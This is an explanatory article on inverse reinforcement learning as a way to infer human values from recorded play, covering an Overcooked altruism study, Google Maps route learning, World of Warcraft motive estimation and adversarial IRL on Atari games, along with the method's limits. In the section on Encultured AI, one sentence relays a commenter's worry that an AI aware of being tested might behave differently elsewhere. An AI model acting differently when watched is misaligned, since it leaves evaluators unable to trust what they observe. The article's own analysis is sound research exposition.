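# Learning human values from watching people play: inverse reinforcement learning and what demonstrations fail to convey

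## Background: rewards, values and the case for watching people play

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use a record of someone's behaviour to estimate what that person was trying to achieve. The program produces a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. It chooses the numbers so that someone trying to build up a high total would have behaved roughly as the recorded person did. Researchers have applied IRL to travellers choosing routes and to people playing computer games. Some of these researchers hope machines could learn human values this way, without anyone having to write the values down.

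In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked* to measure how altruistic its players were and to teach that tendency to a machine. Two cooks share a kitchen split down the middle, each with a stove, a store of onions and a separate score. A soup takes three onions, a delivered soup earns its cook 10 points, and the round lasts 60 seconds. The cook on the left has onions nearby, while the cook on the right has to walk a long way to reach any. Between the two halves is a square where one cook can leave an onion for the other. Suppose the left-hand cook leaves an onion there and goes back for another, which takes several seconds and earns that cook no points. The data for the method are actions like this one.

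The record shows that the player gave the onion away and lost time by doing so, but not why. Kindness would explain it, but so would a feeling that the layout was unfair, a hope of getting something back, a mistaken belief that the two scores count together, a wish to look generous to whoever reads the data, or a slip of the finger. A longer record helps with some of these, since slips should be rare and a player who gives only when the partner is short of onions is probably responding to the shortage. But even a very long record contains only positions and moves, so evidence about motives has to come from elsewhere. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study that they measured only behaviour and did not examine what players believed or intended towards the partner.

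### The kitchen as a decision problem

To get from moves to anything like a motive, IRL needs a formal description of the player's situation. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering both economics and machine learning, define it by five ingredients, given here in common notation:

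- a set of states *S*. In the kitchen, a state *s* records where both cooks stand, what each is holding, how many onions are in each pot, what lies on the shared square and how much time is left;
- a set of actions *A*, such as stepping left or putting down an onion;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*);
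- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the game got there. For the left-hand cook, the partner is part of *P*, because whether the onion is still on the square a second later depends partly on what the partner does.

A policy *π*(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. The model takes the player to be choosing a policy that makes the expected discounted total as large as possible:

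*V*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γ r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ], starting from *s*₀ = *s*.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on), and searches for a reward that would explain them.

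The kitchen has too many possible arrangements to estimate a separate reward for each, so researchers usually describe each state by a few measured properties, called features, and define the reward as a weighted sum of them: *r*(*s*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ(*s*). One feature might be the number of onions in the player's own pot, and another whether the other cook is holding an onion. The algorithm then only has to find the weights, but it can't find a weight for a feature that the researchers didn't include.

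An example with invented numbers shows how a player's move can provide evidence about a reward weight. Suppose a player is ten steps from delivering a soup, and could instead make a four-step detour that puts an onion on the shared square at step two and delays the soup to step fourteen. Let *γ* be 0.9, and let the only rewards be 10 for the soup and an unknown *w* for the onion on the square. Delivering the soup without the detour is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.49. The detour is worth 0.81*w* + 2.29. So a player who takes the detour, and who never makes mistakes, must have a *w* of at least 1.48. The detour doesn't set an upper limit, since it is equally consistent with a *w* of 2 or 200. An upper limit has to come from occasions when the player kept the onion. The minimum also depends on a guess about the player's patience, and falls to 0.36 if *γ* is 0.99.

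### Four answers to "what does the player want?"

Calling *w* the player's value for helping is ambiguous, because the phrase can refer to four different things. Most of the difficulties with learning values from play come from confusing them.

The game goal is the objective that the designers write into the rules, here to make as many soups as possible, and it is the same for every player. The fitted reward function is the output of IRL, a set of weights on features that researchers picked, estimated under an assumption about how people choose. Researchers fit it because it may well put weight on things that aren't in the rules. A value is something a person cares about and would endorse on reflection, inside the game or outside it. Intent is what a person wants a machine to learn or do. Someone who is simply playing may have no such intent, because they aren't thinking about a machine.

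A father playing chess with his six-year-old daughter may quietly leave his queen where she can take it. The goal of the game is to win, and Rawat and Rust use chess as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward function fitted to the father's moves would put a positive weight on losing pieces. He values his daughter's enjoyment, or perhaps her sticking with chess, and neither is a property of the board. If a programmer asked for his game records to train a chess engine, he would presumably hand over different games, because he would intend the engine to play well. More games with his daughter would make the fitted weights more precise, but an algorithm given only the board still could not infer from them that he values her enjoyment.

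The four are often close enough that nobody needs to separate them. A driver who wants to get home takes the quick road, and a reward function that penalises travel time describes that aim fairly well. Altruism in a cooking game is a harder case, and Oliveira and colleagues seem aware of this. They write of learning cultural values, but they also call for empirical work on how far such a model reflects the values that members of a group actually hold.

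### Copying the actions, or estimating what lies behind them

In imitation learning, a machine learns by copying the actions people demonstrate, without needing a reward function. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded state-action pair as a training example and adjusts a policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log *π*(*a* | *s*) over the record. Rawat and Rust point out that this does not require assuming that the demonstrator acted optimally. It also suits skills that people have but cannot explain, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example given in the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

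A cloned policy can fail when its surroundings change. If the onion store moves to the opposite wall, a policy that has only learned to step left from a particular tile will keep stepping left, towards where the store used to be. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) focuses on this problem and includes an example in which a policy transferred unchanged to a new environment produces "quite meaningless behaviors". Cloning does not always fail this badly, and more varied demonstrations would help. *Physical AI* recommends checking what the data covered, along with other practical causes, before blaming the method. Still, a low error on the recorded states does not guarantee success in states the demonstrators never visited.

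A reward function might still apply in the new kitchen. If an onion on the shared square was worth 2 to the player in the old kitchen, it may be worth 2 in the new one, and the machine can work out a new route to the store by itself. This ability to transfer was much of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from the beginning. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour and derived three algorithms for doing so. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. They preferred the reward to the policy because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in Jordan Alexander's introduction to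 the subject, *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes much the same comparison, calling IRL the more generalisable approach because it looks for what matters in an expert's behaviour instead of mimicking each action.

Economists had reached a similar idea independently, and a study of Danish car taxes shows how estimating people's preferences can help predict their behaviour under new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and has varied the rate so little that a purely descriptive model of past purchases gives almost no guide to what Danes would do under a lower one. In the study, which Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how people with those preferences would buy and trade cars under other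 taxes. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers there estimated a preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations computed from it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. So the method can work very well, at least for learning which routes people prefer.

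Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can transfer "in principle", but that demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine it. Several reward functions may fit the player's behaviour in the old kitchen equally well but recommend different actions in the new one. The machine's features may also leave out the player's reason for acting. Suppose the player gave onions away because the other cook had the longer walk, and the new layout makes the walks equal. The player would now stop, but a machine that had learned a fixed weight for "onion on the square" might keep giving onions away.

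### Why researchers use games

A game leaves a fuller record than most of life does. Oliveira and colleagues stored the whole sequence of game states, including the board, both cooks' actions, the time and the scores. No such record exists for an act of kindness in an ordinary kitchen, where an observer would have to guess what the helper had noticed and what else the helper could have done.

Researchers can also arrange the choice they want to study. In a designed game, where the rules and layout are meant to reveal something about the player, they decide who has the shorter walk and how much a player gives up by helping. They can also control the partner's behavior by using a scripted program as the partner without telling the player, as the cooking study did. Players are easy to recruit online in large numbers, and their mistakes have no serious consequences. But the low stakes limit what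 researchers can learn, because a player who gives away something that hardly matters has not shown much about what they would do with something that does.

*Announcing Encultured AI* (2022) set out the most ambitious proposal along these lines, a start-up's plan to build a video game for testing whether AI systems can get along with people. The plan was broader than IRL. If an experimental AI spoiled a game world that people were enjoying, by wrecking what they had built or damaging the culture among them, that would be a good reason not to let it act autonomously in the real world. The company wanted to eventually challenge leading laboratories to have their systems play "in a way that humans end up endorsing". Since people pay for games they find fun, it would also have a financial incentive to make the game enjoyable.

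It is worrying if an AI ruins a game, but good behaviour in a game is weaker evidence because it may not carry over to other settings. One reader commenting on the announcement objected that a system that realised it was being tested might act quite differently elsewhere. Another, who had abandoned several game projects, put the chance at about 80% that the founders would find the work too hard and give up within a year. About two years after the announcement, a commenter noted that the company had moved into healthcare and asked for a postmortem on the game. The company now does business as HealthcareAgents. Healthcare had been close to its first choice during planning, but privacy law made the data hard to get. The episode is good evidence of why a game appeals to people who work on AI safety, but not of how well such a game would have worked.

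### Watching people and asking them

A more direct way to find out what people value is to ask them. In the Moral Machine survey, people chose what a self-driving car should do in hypothetical crashes where somebody had to come to harm. Oliveira and colleagues contrasted their own approach with this one. They wanted a machine to absorb values implicitly, by observing and interacting with the people around it, as they argue a child does, so they recorded what players did and asked them no moral questions.

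Asking people about their values has two advantages over watching them play. A question can be about the value itself, so researchers don't have to infer a motive from a detour, and it can cover events that no experimenter could ethically stage. But respondents give up nothing by answering. Few have ever had to decide whom a car should hit, and they may describe the person they would like to be. A player who gives up an onion in a cooking game loses something, even if only a few seconds, and has to decide under time pressure.

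The two methods also give evidence about different parts of what a value is. A considered judgement is closer to what a person would endorse on reflection, while conduct is closer to what the person cares about enough to give something up for. Someone might sincerely answer that the better-placed cook ought to share, then keep every onion for the full sixty seconds. An observer with both the answer and the recording would see a mismatch to explain, but an IRL algorithm trained on the recording alone would return a low weight for sharing.

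## How inverse reinforcement learning turns recorded play into a reward function

An IRL program arrives at that low weight by repeated guessing. It tries a set of weights, works out how a player with those weights would behave, checks the result against the recording and adjusts the weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a version of this loop that many later methods extend. In the cooking game it would go like this:

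1. The researchers choose the features, say one for a delivered soup and one for an onion left on the shared square, and count how often each occurs in an average recorded round.
2. The program starts from an arbitrary guess at the weights, such as zero for both.
3. It computes the policy those weights imply.
4. It follows that policy through the game to find how often the imagined player would reach each state, and so how many soups and shared onions to expect per round.
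5. It compares those expectations with the record. If the imagined player shares seven onions a round and the real one shared four, the weight on sharing is too high and the program lowers it.
6. It goes back to step 3 with the new weights, and stops once the corrections become negligible.

Step 3 takes most of the computing because each new guess requires working out how someone would play the entire game. Economists can reduce this work if they accept a noisier estimate. As Rawat and Rust explain, Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that researchers can first estimate from the record how often people take each action in each state, then use those frequencies to avoid solving the whole problem again for every guess.

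The same step also requires a theory of how people choose, because a reward function alone does not specify how reliably someone will pursue it.

### How often people take the better option

If a player never makes mistakes, their choice to take or decline a detour to share an onion sets a limit on the weight they give to sharing. If the same player takes the detour once and declines it the next time, in identical circumstances, the only weight that fits both choices is the one that makes the two options exactly equal. Real players are inconsistent all the time, so a method that assumed perfect choice would have trouble fitting their play at all.

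Most IRL methods therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people take better actions more often but not always:

*π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ*ₐ′* exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a′*))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, including later rewards, and the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter *β* sets how consistent the player is. When *β* is zero, the player acts at random, and when it is large, the player almost always takes the best action.

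Suppose a player picks up 100 onions, cooks 84 and shares 16. To keep the sums short, treat each onion as a separate one-step choice made in the same circumstances. Dividing the probability of cooking by the probability of sharing cancels the denominator and leaves

*β* (*Q*(cook) − *Q*(share)) = ln(84/16) ≈ 1.66.

If *β* is 1, cooking an onion is worth 1.66 more to this player than sharing it. If *β* is 2, the difference is only 0.83. The data determine only the product of *β* and this difference, not either one alone. Observing ten thousand onions shared at the same rate would give a more precise estimate of the product, but *β* would still be unknown. Even if *β* were known, choice frequencies would determine only the differences between the values of actions, as Rawat and Rust show for the general case.

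The game's own points don't settle how much a player values sharing, because the estimate still depends on *β*, which nobody measured. A three-onion soup earns 10 points, so a cooked onion might count as 3.33. Sharing an onion is then worth about 1.7 to the player if *β* is 1, 2.5 if *β* is 2, and only 0.02 if *β* is 0.5. The same 16 onions therefore fit both a player who values giving an onion away three quarters as much as cooking it and a careless player with practically no interest in the partner. Gleave and Toyer's formulas have no separate *β*, which amounts to setting it to 1 and including its effect in the size of the rewards.

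There are also two ways to interpret the randomness. Gleave and Toyer describe it as treating a demonstrator's poorer actions as random mistakes. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the person always picks the best option but has reasons the observer can't see. If those hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, the same formula results. Some of the 16 shared onions may be slips under the first interpretation, while under the second each may mark a moment when the player noticed the partner standing idle and felt sorry for them. The difference matters for learning about kindness, but choice frequencies can't reveal which interpretation is right because both predict the same ones. Both also treat departures from the apparent best choice as random, so neither describes systematic mistakes.

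### From one choice to a whole round

In the actual kitchen an onion given away now affects what the player can do ten seconds later, so the program has to include the future in *Q*. It does this by working backwards from the end of the round. At the last step *Q* is simply the reward. At every earlier step, with *β* set to 1,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* E[*V*(*s′*)], where *V*(*s*) = log Σ*ₐ* exp *Q*(*s*, *a*),

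and the policy is *π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)). Researchers call this soft value iteration, because the logarithm of summed exponentials behaves like a blurred maximum. With two options worth 3 and 1, the ordinary maximum is 3 and the soft one is about 3.13.

When every action has a certain result and the starting position is fixed, these probabilities multiply out to something very simple. Leave out discounting, which hardly matters in a 60-second round, and the probability of a whole trajectory *τ*, meaning one complete sequence of states and actions, is

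*P*(*τ* | *w*) = exp(*R*(*τ*)) / *Z*(*w*),

where *R*(*τ*) is the total reward collected along the way under weights *w*, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over every trajectory the game allows. A round that earns 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Two rounds with the same total are equally likely, however different they look on the screen.

This is the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Many probability distributions over rounds would reproduce the player's average numbers of soups and shared onions. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out one, which assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. The result is the exponential formula above. Gleave and Toyer mention as a further justification that this choice minimises expected loss against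 an adversary who picks the true distribution from those that fit. The model is a sensible way to make predictions, but it does not establish that the fitted reward is the player's own.

The exponential formula can mispredict behavior when outcomes depend on chance. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can take a long, safe path to a state worth 1, or a shortcut that gets there half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's average value is −49.5. But inserting the 50% chance into the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of only log 2, or about 0.69, so the model can predict that a sensible agent will take the shortcut. The same problem arises in a kitchen with an unpredictable partner, because a player who shares an onion can't choose whether the partner will do anything useful with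 it.

Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, removes this error by counting only the randomness in the player's own choices. It requires that an action not depend on later states, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes. The backward calculation of *Q* and *V* already meets this condition because it averages over what might happen next. The two versions are the same when each action has only one possible outcome.

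### Correcting the weights

The program looks for the weights that make the recorded rounds most probable, so it needs to know in which direction the probability rises. For an average recorded round, the log-likelihood is the total reward minus log *Z*(*w*). The total reward is just the weights multiplied by the feature counts, so its slope is the counts themselves. The slope of log *Z*(*w*) is the average count over all possible rounds, each weighted by how probable the current guess makes it. Subtracting gives

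∇*L*(*w*) = Σ*ₛ* [*μ*(observed visits to *s*) − *μ*(expected visits to *s*)] *φ*(*s*),

where each *μ* is an average number of visits per round and *φ*(*s*) lists the features of state *s*. For features that describe actions, such as putting an onion down, the counts are of state-action pairs, and nothing else changes. This is the comparison in step 5 of the loop.

In the example of the 100 onions, the reward for cooking is fixed at 0, *β* is 1, and *w* is the reward for sharing. At a first guess of *w* = 0, the expected number of shared onions is 50. The record has 16, so the slope is −34. Moving *w* by 0.04 times the slope brings it to −1.36, where the expected number is 20.4. The next two corrections bring *w* to −1.54 and −1.60, with 17.7 and then 16.7 shared onions expected. The process settles at −1.66, where the expected number is 16 and the slope is zero. This is the same answer that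 ln(84/16) gave directly. A real game has too many interlocking choices for the direct calculation, so the program has to correct its guess step by step.

Once the loop has finished, the imagined player and the real one have the same average feature counts. If the real player's reward is a weighted sum of exactly these features, a machine with matching counts earns as much as the player did under the player's own reward function, even if the machine has the weights wrong. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built a method on this fact in 2004, and researchers call the approach feature matching.

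The guarantee applies only in the original environment and depends on having the right features. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) note in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* that the result of Abbeel and Ng's method may be arbitrarily bad in an environment where the rewards are the same but actions have different effects. And if no feature records when the partner is short of onions, a machine could share exactly as many onions as the human player did but leave them all when the partner had plenty.

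The basic method is still in use. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to payment fraud, estimating feature counts from samples and alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy.

### What the main variants take as given

The earliest methods did not model mistakes. Ng and Russell searched for rewards that would make the recorded policy optimal. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient, a reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring rewards under which the recorded action beats the next best by as wide a margin as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Later margin-based methods look for a reward under which the demonstrated path outscores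 the alternatives by a set amount. They take little computation, since they need only find the single best path for each candidate reward, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* rates them as highly effective when one reward function is clearly better than the rest. However, they need demonstrations that are close to optimal, so a recording with 16 shared onions scattered among 84 cooked ones would be hard to use.

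Bayesian IRL keeps a whole range of rewards in play. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed it in 2007. The user starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward function is before anyone has seen the data, and the program updates it by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*r* | record) ∝ *P*(record | *r*) × *P*(*r*).

With *β* fixed at 1 and a prior that favours no value over another, there is about a 95% probability, given the 100 onions, that the gap in favour of cooking is between 1.1 and 2.2. This range is more informative than the single estimate of 1.66, and a machine could use its width to decide when to ask before acting. But the range includes only the uncertainty that someone built into the model. Letting *β* vary too would widen it by an amount that depended on the prior for *β*, because *β* cannot be determined from the onions.

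In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had so far worked only in relatively simple environments. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more scalable method that preserves uncertainty about the reward and performs competitively with leading imitation-learning methods. The paper describes the work as a step towards higher-dimensional settings, which suggests that scaling Bayesian IRL has become easier but is still difficult.

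Deep maximum-entropy IRL replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Researchers still choose the network's inputs, but the reward can depend on combinations of them that nobody thought to specify, such as an onion on the square mattering only when the partner's pot is nearly full. The correction is still observed minus expected, with the network's slopes in place of the feature counts. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching justification no longer applies once the reward is non-linear, although the method still appears to work well in practice. According to Tucker and colleagues, the original version also requires a finite set of states and complete knowledge of what each action does.

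Adversarial IRL drops the requirement to know the game's workings in advance, provided the program can play the game or a simulation of it. It trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the recorded player. The other is a discriminator, which looks at a state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the real player:

*D*(*s*, *a*) = exp *f*(*s*, *a*) / (exp *f*(*s*, *a*) + *π*(*a* | *s*)).

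The function *f* serves as the reward. If training succeeds, the policy becomes indistinguishable from the player and the discriminator can do no better than output ½, which happens when *f*(*s*, *a*) equals log *π*(*a* | *s*). At that point *f* is the advantage, the amount by which an action's value differs from the soft value of the state. The advantage combines the immediate reward for an action with the value of everything that follows from it in that particular kitchen, so it is not quite the reward. Recovering the reward from it takes further assumptions, and Gleave and Toyer's theorems about the method all require each action to have only one possible outcome in a given state. A close relative, generative adversarial imitation learning, uses the same kind of contest mainly to obtain the policy. Its discriminator supplies what *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes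 as "reward-like feedback".

These programs can also seem to succeed for reasons unrelated to what they learned. In Hopper, a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot has to stay upright, the episode ends when the robot falls. Rewarding the robot equally for every step before it falls is enough to produce competent-looking hopping. Some IRL programs treat the reward after an episode ends as zero, and some use network designs that force the learned reward to be positive before then. A program that does both may do well in Hopper whatever it inferred from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on episodes of fixed length, such as the 60-second cooking round.

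### Learning from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) scales the loop to about 200 million states. Each road segment is a state, and each permitted move to the next segment is an action. The demonstrations are trips that people made with navigation switched on over two weeks, 110 million for training and 10 million for checking. An average drive covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments. A neural network scores each link in the road network by features that include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and road type. The model then adds a separate adjustment for each link, and these adjustments make up almost all of its 360 million parameters. Training took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

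Learning a reward was more practical here than learning a policy, because the best turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination and a policy would need a separate answer for each one. The reward for each link needs to be computed only once, and an ordinary route-finding algorithm can then use it for any journey. The learned reward therefore transfers well to new goals, but the engineers trained separate models for different regions, and each model did worse outside its own region.

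The improvement of 16 to 24% is a relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% under a hand-tuned system to 49.6%, a reported relative gain of 15.9%, so about half of the recommended routes still differed somewhere from the driver's. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1%, but worldwide data were not available for them, so this figure appears to come from a smaller set of test cities. A more lenient measure, the overlap between the recommended route and the one travelled, rose from 69% to 72% for driving.

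The study also compared several families of algorithm on the same roads, in nine test cities. With the richest reward model, a margin-based method matched 46.8% of drives exactly, Bayesian IRL (in a simplified version that returns a single best reward) 49.9%, and maximum entropy 50.1%. The engineers' own method reached 50.3%. It assumes that people weigh many possible paths for the next stretch of road and expect to take the best route from there. The engineers suggest that people may plan in roughly this way, but a lead of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for that. Allowing for inconsistent choices clearly helped, but the exact form of the inconsistency made little difference to the results. A researcher who wants to know how people choose, as well as where they will drive, can therefore learn little from route matching alone.

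Inferring values from a game is much harder than inferring route preferences. A driver using navigation has typed in the destination, so the program only has to learn which routes the driver prefers. A left turn also leads to the same street every time, whereas a partner in a kitchen game may act unpredictably. The unknown *β* matters little for navigation because doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged, but in a study of altruism, researchers want to measure the size of the reward. The engineers could also check their answers against 10 million other trips. A researcher who infers a weight for sharing can check whether it predicts further sharing, but has no record of what the player values.

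Even on the roads, some of the learned rewards are not preferences, as the engineers acknowledge. The map wrongly marked one road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. The hand-set penalties therefore sent traffic on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program accounted for this by attaching a large positive reward to the gated segment. The result is excellent for giving directions, since it sends people the way they actually go, but treating the reward as a preference would wrongly imply that drivers value the gate itself.

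## What has been inferred from players of ordinary games

A few researchers have tried to infer players' aims, or the rewards behind simpler kinds of play, from games that were not designed to reveal players' values. Unlike drivers using navigation, players of *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game where thousands of people share a world, haven't told anyone what they are there for. On the same evening, one may be killing monsters to gain levels while another keeps a friend company.

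### Five motives in *World of Warcraft*

In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) used three years of logs from more than 70,000 players on one server. The logs show, at ten-minute intervals, which zone each character was in and details such as level, class and guild (a lasting group of players). Wang and colleagues tried to explain players' choices to stay in the same zone or move to another.

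Wang and colleagues started with ten motives identified by Nick Yee's survey of 30,000 online game players. They kept five that appeared often in the logs and defined a measure for each. They estimated the weights for the whole player community.

| Motive | Measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | speed of gaining levels, compared with the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
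| Teamwork | recent visits to zones with teamwork features | 0.16 |
| Escapism | length of the session and number of consecutive days logged in | 0.12 |
| Competition | visits to zones where players fight each other | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues had only the logs, with no simulator to show how an imagined player would behave, so they split the problem in two. They began with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of an action from recorded steps. For each motive *i*, the program goes through the log and repeatedly moves its estimate of *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) towards

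*fᵢ* + *γ* max*ₐ′* *Qᵢ*(*s′*, *a′*),

which is the immediate reward for that motive plus the discounted value of the best next move. Every possible move then has five values, each calculated as if the player cared about nothing else.

The program then looks for non-negative weights, summing to 1, under which the moves people made score at least as well as the moves they passed up. Real players never satisfy this completely, so the program minimises the total shortfall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying put scores 3 for advancement and 0 for teamwork, while joining a dungeon group scores 1 for advancement and 4 for teamwork. If these are the only two motives, a player who joins the group must have a teamwork weight of at least a third, and one who stays put must have a teamwork weight of at most a third.

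The weights differed between groups in ways that fit what people already knew about the game. Players below level 50 had a higher weight on advancement than more experienced players. Warriors also had a higher weight on advancement, while priests, whose spells mostly heal and strengthen teammates, had a higher weight on relationship. Guild members had higher weights on teamwork and relationship than players without a guild.

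Wang and colleagues also used their model to predict each player's next zone, from between a few and more than a hundred options. It was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 45.9% when they assumed that players cared only about advancement and 31.0% for a classifier that copied players' moves directly. Adding random noise to the weights lowered accuracy to 52.5%, so the exact weights seem to matter somewhat. This is decent evidence that people were doing more than levelling up. But the study does not report the accuracy of predicting that everyone stays where they are, which could be high with entries ten minutes apart, and it mentions no separate set of test records.

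### The limits of a list of motives

Yee's ten motives include discovery, but the five in the study do not. The program has no weight for curiosity, so if a player rides to a distant zone for the scenery, it must attribute the trip to one of the five motives or treat it as a mistake. The teamwork measure counts any zone controlled by the Alliance, one of the game's two factions, so a sightseer who prefers Alliance landscapes would look like a team player. The error wouldn't show up in the program's predictions, because a high weight on teamwork would correctly predict more visits to those zones.

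This limit was known before the *World of Warcraft* study. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) proposed describing players of the strategy game *Civilization IV* by a set of preference weights, and noted that an expert must define the features separately for each game.

Even a motive on the list can get a misleading weight. Moving between zones has little obvious effect on how long someone has belonged to a guild, so the relationship score may be nearly the same whichever zone a player picks. If so, it would rarely make a recorded choice look wrong, and the program could reduce its total shortfall by giving relationship more weight. Some of the 0.21 may come from this. The weights also depend on units. Counting visits to fighting zones in tens would change the weight on competition even if people played the same way.

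Another difficulty arose in November 2008, when an expansion raised the game's highest level from 70 to 80 and the estimated weights on advancement and competition rose sharply. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a rise in motivation, which may be right. But before the expansion, a player at level 70 had no levels left to gain, so their moves gave no evidence of how much they wanted to advance. An unchanged wish to advance could have produced much the same rise in that weight once there were new levels to reach.

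Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with people who spend hundreds of hours on solo quests and gain few levels. These players may enjoy the quests, or they may not know a faster way to level up, and the method has trouble distinguishing these two cases.

### Learning from the screen

One way to avoid choosing motives by hand is to give the learning program the picture that a player sees. Tucker and colleagues tried this in 2018 by adapting adversarial IRL to two games. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks. Enduro is an Atari racing game with curving roads, other cars and changing colours. The demonstrations were eight recordings of a program that the researchers had trained on the game's own score. This made success easy to measure, but the recordings contained no human motives to infer.

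On Catcher, the best versions played almost as well as the demonstrator. On Enduro, where the demonstrator scored over 400 points, the basic method scored zero, the same as random play. Improved versions scored some points and had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid hitting other cars.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of data in an image. An Atari game in the researchers' standard format gives the program 28,224 numbers at a time, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. Rewards in video games can also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. And good players may do opposite things in the same situation, such as dodging an obstacle sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A program that assigns similar rewards to both may go a little way in each direction and crash.

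With so few recordings, the discriminator, which is meant to tell expert play from imitation, could also memorise the recordings instead of learning what good play looks like. Training it on more of the imitator's play made the biggest difference. The researchers also tried compressing each image into a short description, but standard compression methods often lost the ball or paddle, which a player needs to see, so they designed a method that kept the ball sharper.

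These results are eight years old, so they are weak evidence of what a current system could do. But even with better image processing, someone would still have to interpret what the system learned. A network trained on pixels might give a high value to a stretch of open road without showing whether the player liked speed, safety or the view.

### Paying other players by an inferred reward

If a reward function captures what guided a skilled player, using it to score other people might lead them to play better. *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a 15-second browser game in which players try to touch targets with the cursor. About five targets appear at random each second, and each disappears after one second.

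The researchers learned rewards from two "experts", one of whom was deliberately a weak player. The strong player touched 64 and 58 targets in his two games, and the weak one touched 20 and 21. For each man they estimated two reward functions, using the position of a touched target and the cursor's speed, direction and acceleration. They then changed the targets' values for new players and showed each value by how full the target's centre was. They told these players to earn as many points as possible, but measured the number of targets touched. They expected the strong player's rewards to raise that number and the weak player's to lower it.

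In the first experiment, with 1,078 players in the analysis, one of the strong player's rewards raised the average to 35.1 targets, against 31.9 in the control group. None of the other three rewards had a significant effect. The second experiment, unlike the first, assigned its 2,021 players to groups at random. The same reward produced an average of 33.4 targets, against 33.1 in the control group, a difference easily explained by chance.

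The only significant gain in the second experiment, to 35.1 targets, came from one of the weak player's rewards. Rucker and colleagues had by then changed their prediction for this reward from a fall to a rise, because it had not lowered scores the first time. But they did not adjust for running four tests, and the result (*p* = 0.034) would not be significant under the adjustment they had used before. They conclude that the experiments support their idea, which seems generous. The test was also imperfect because they had removed negative values and trimmed extreme ones to make the rewards easier for people to follow.

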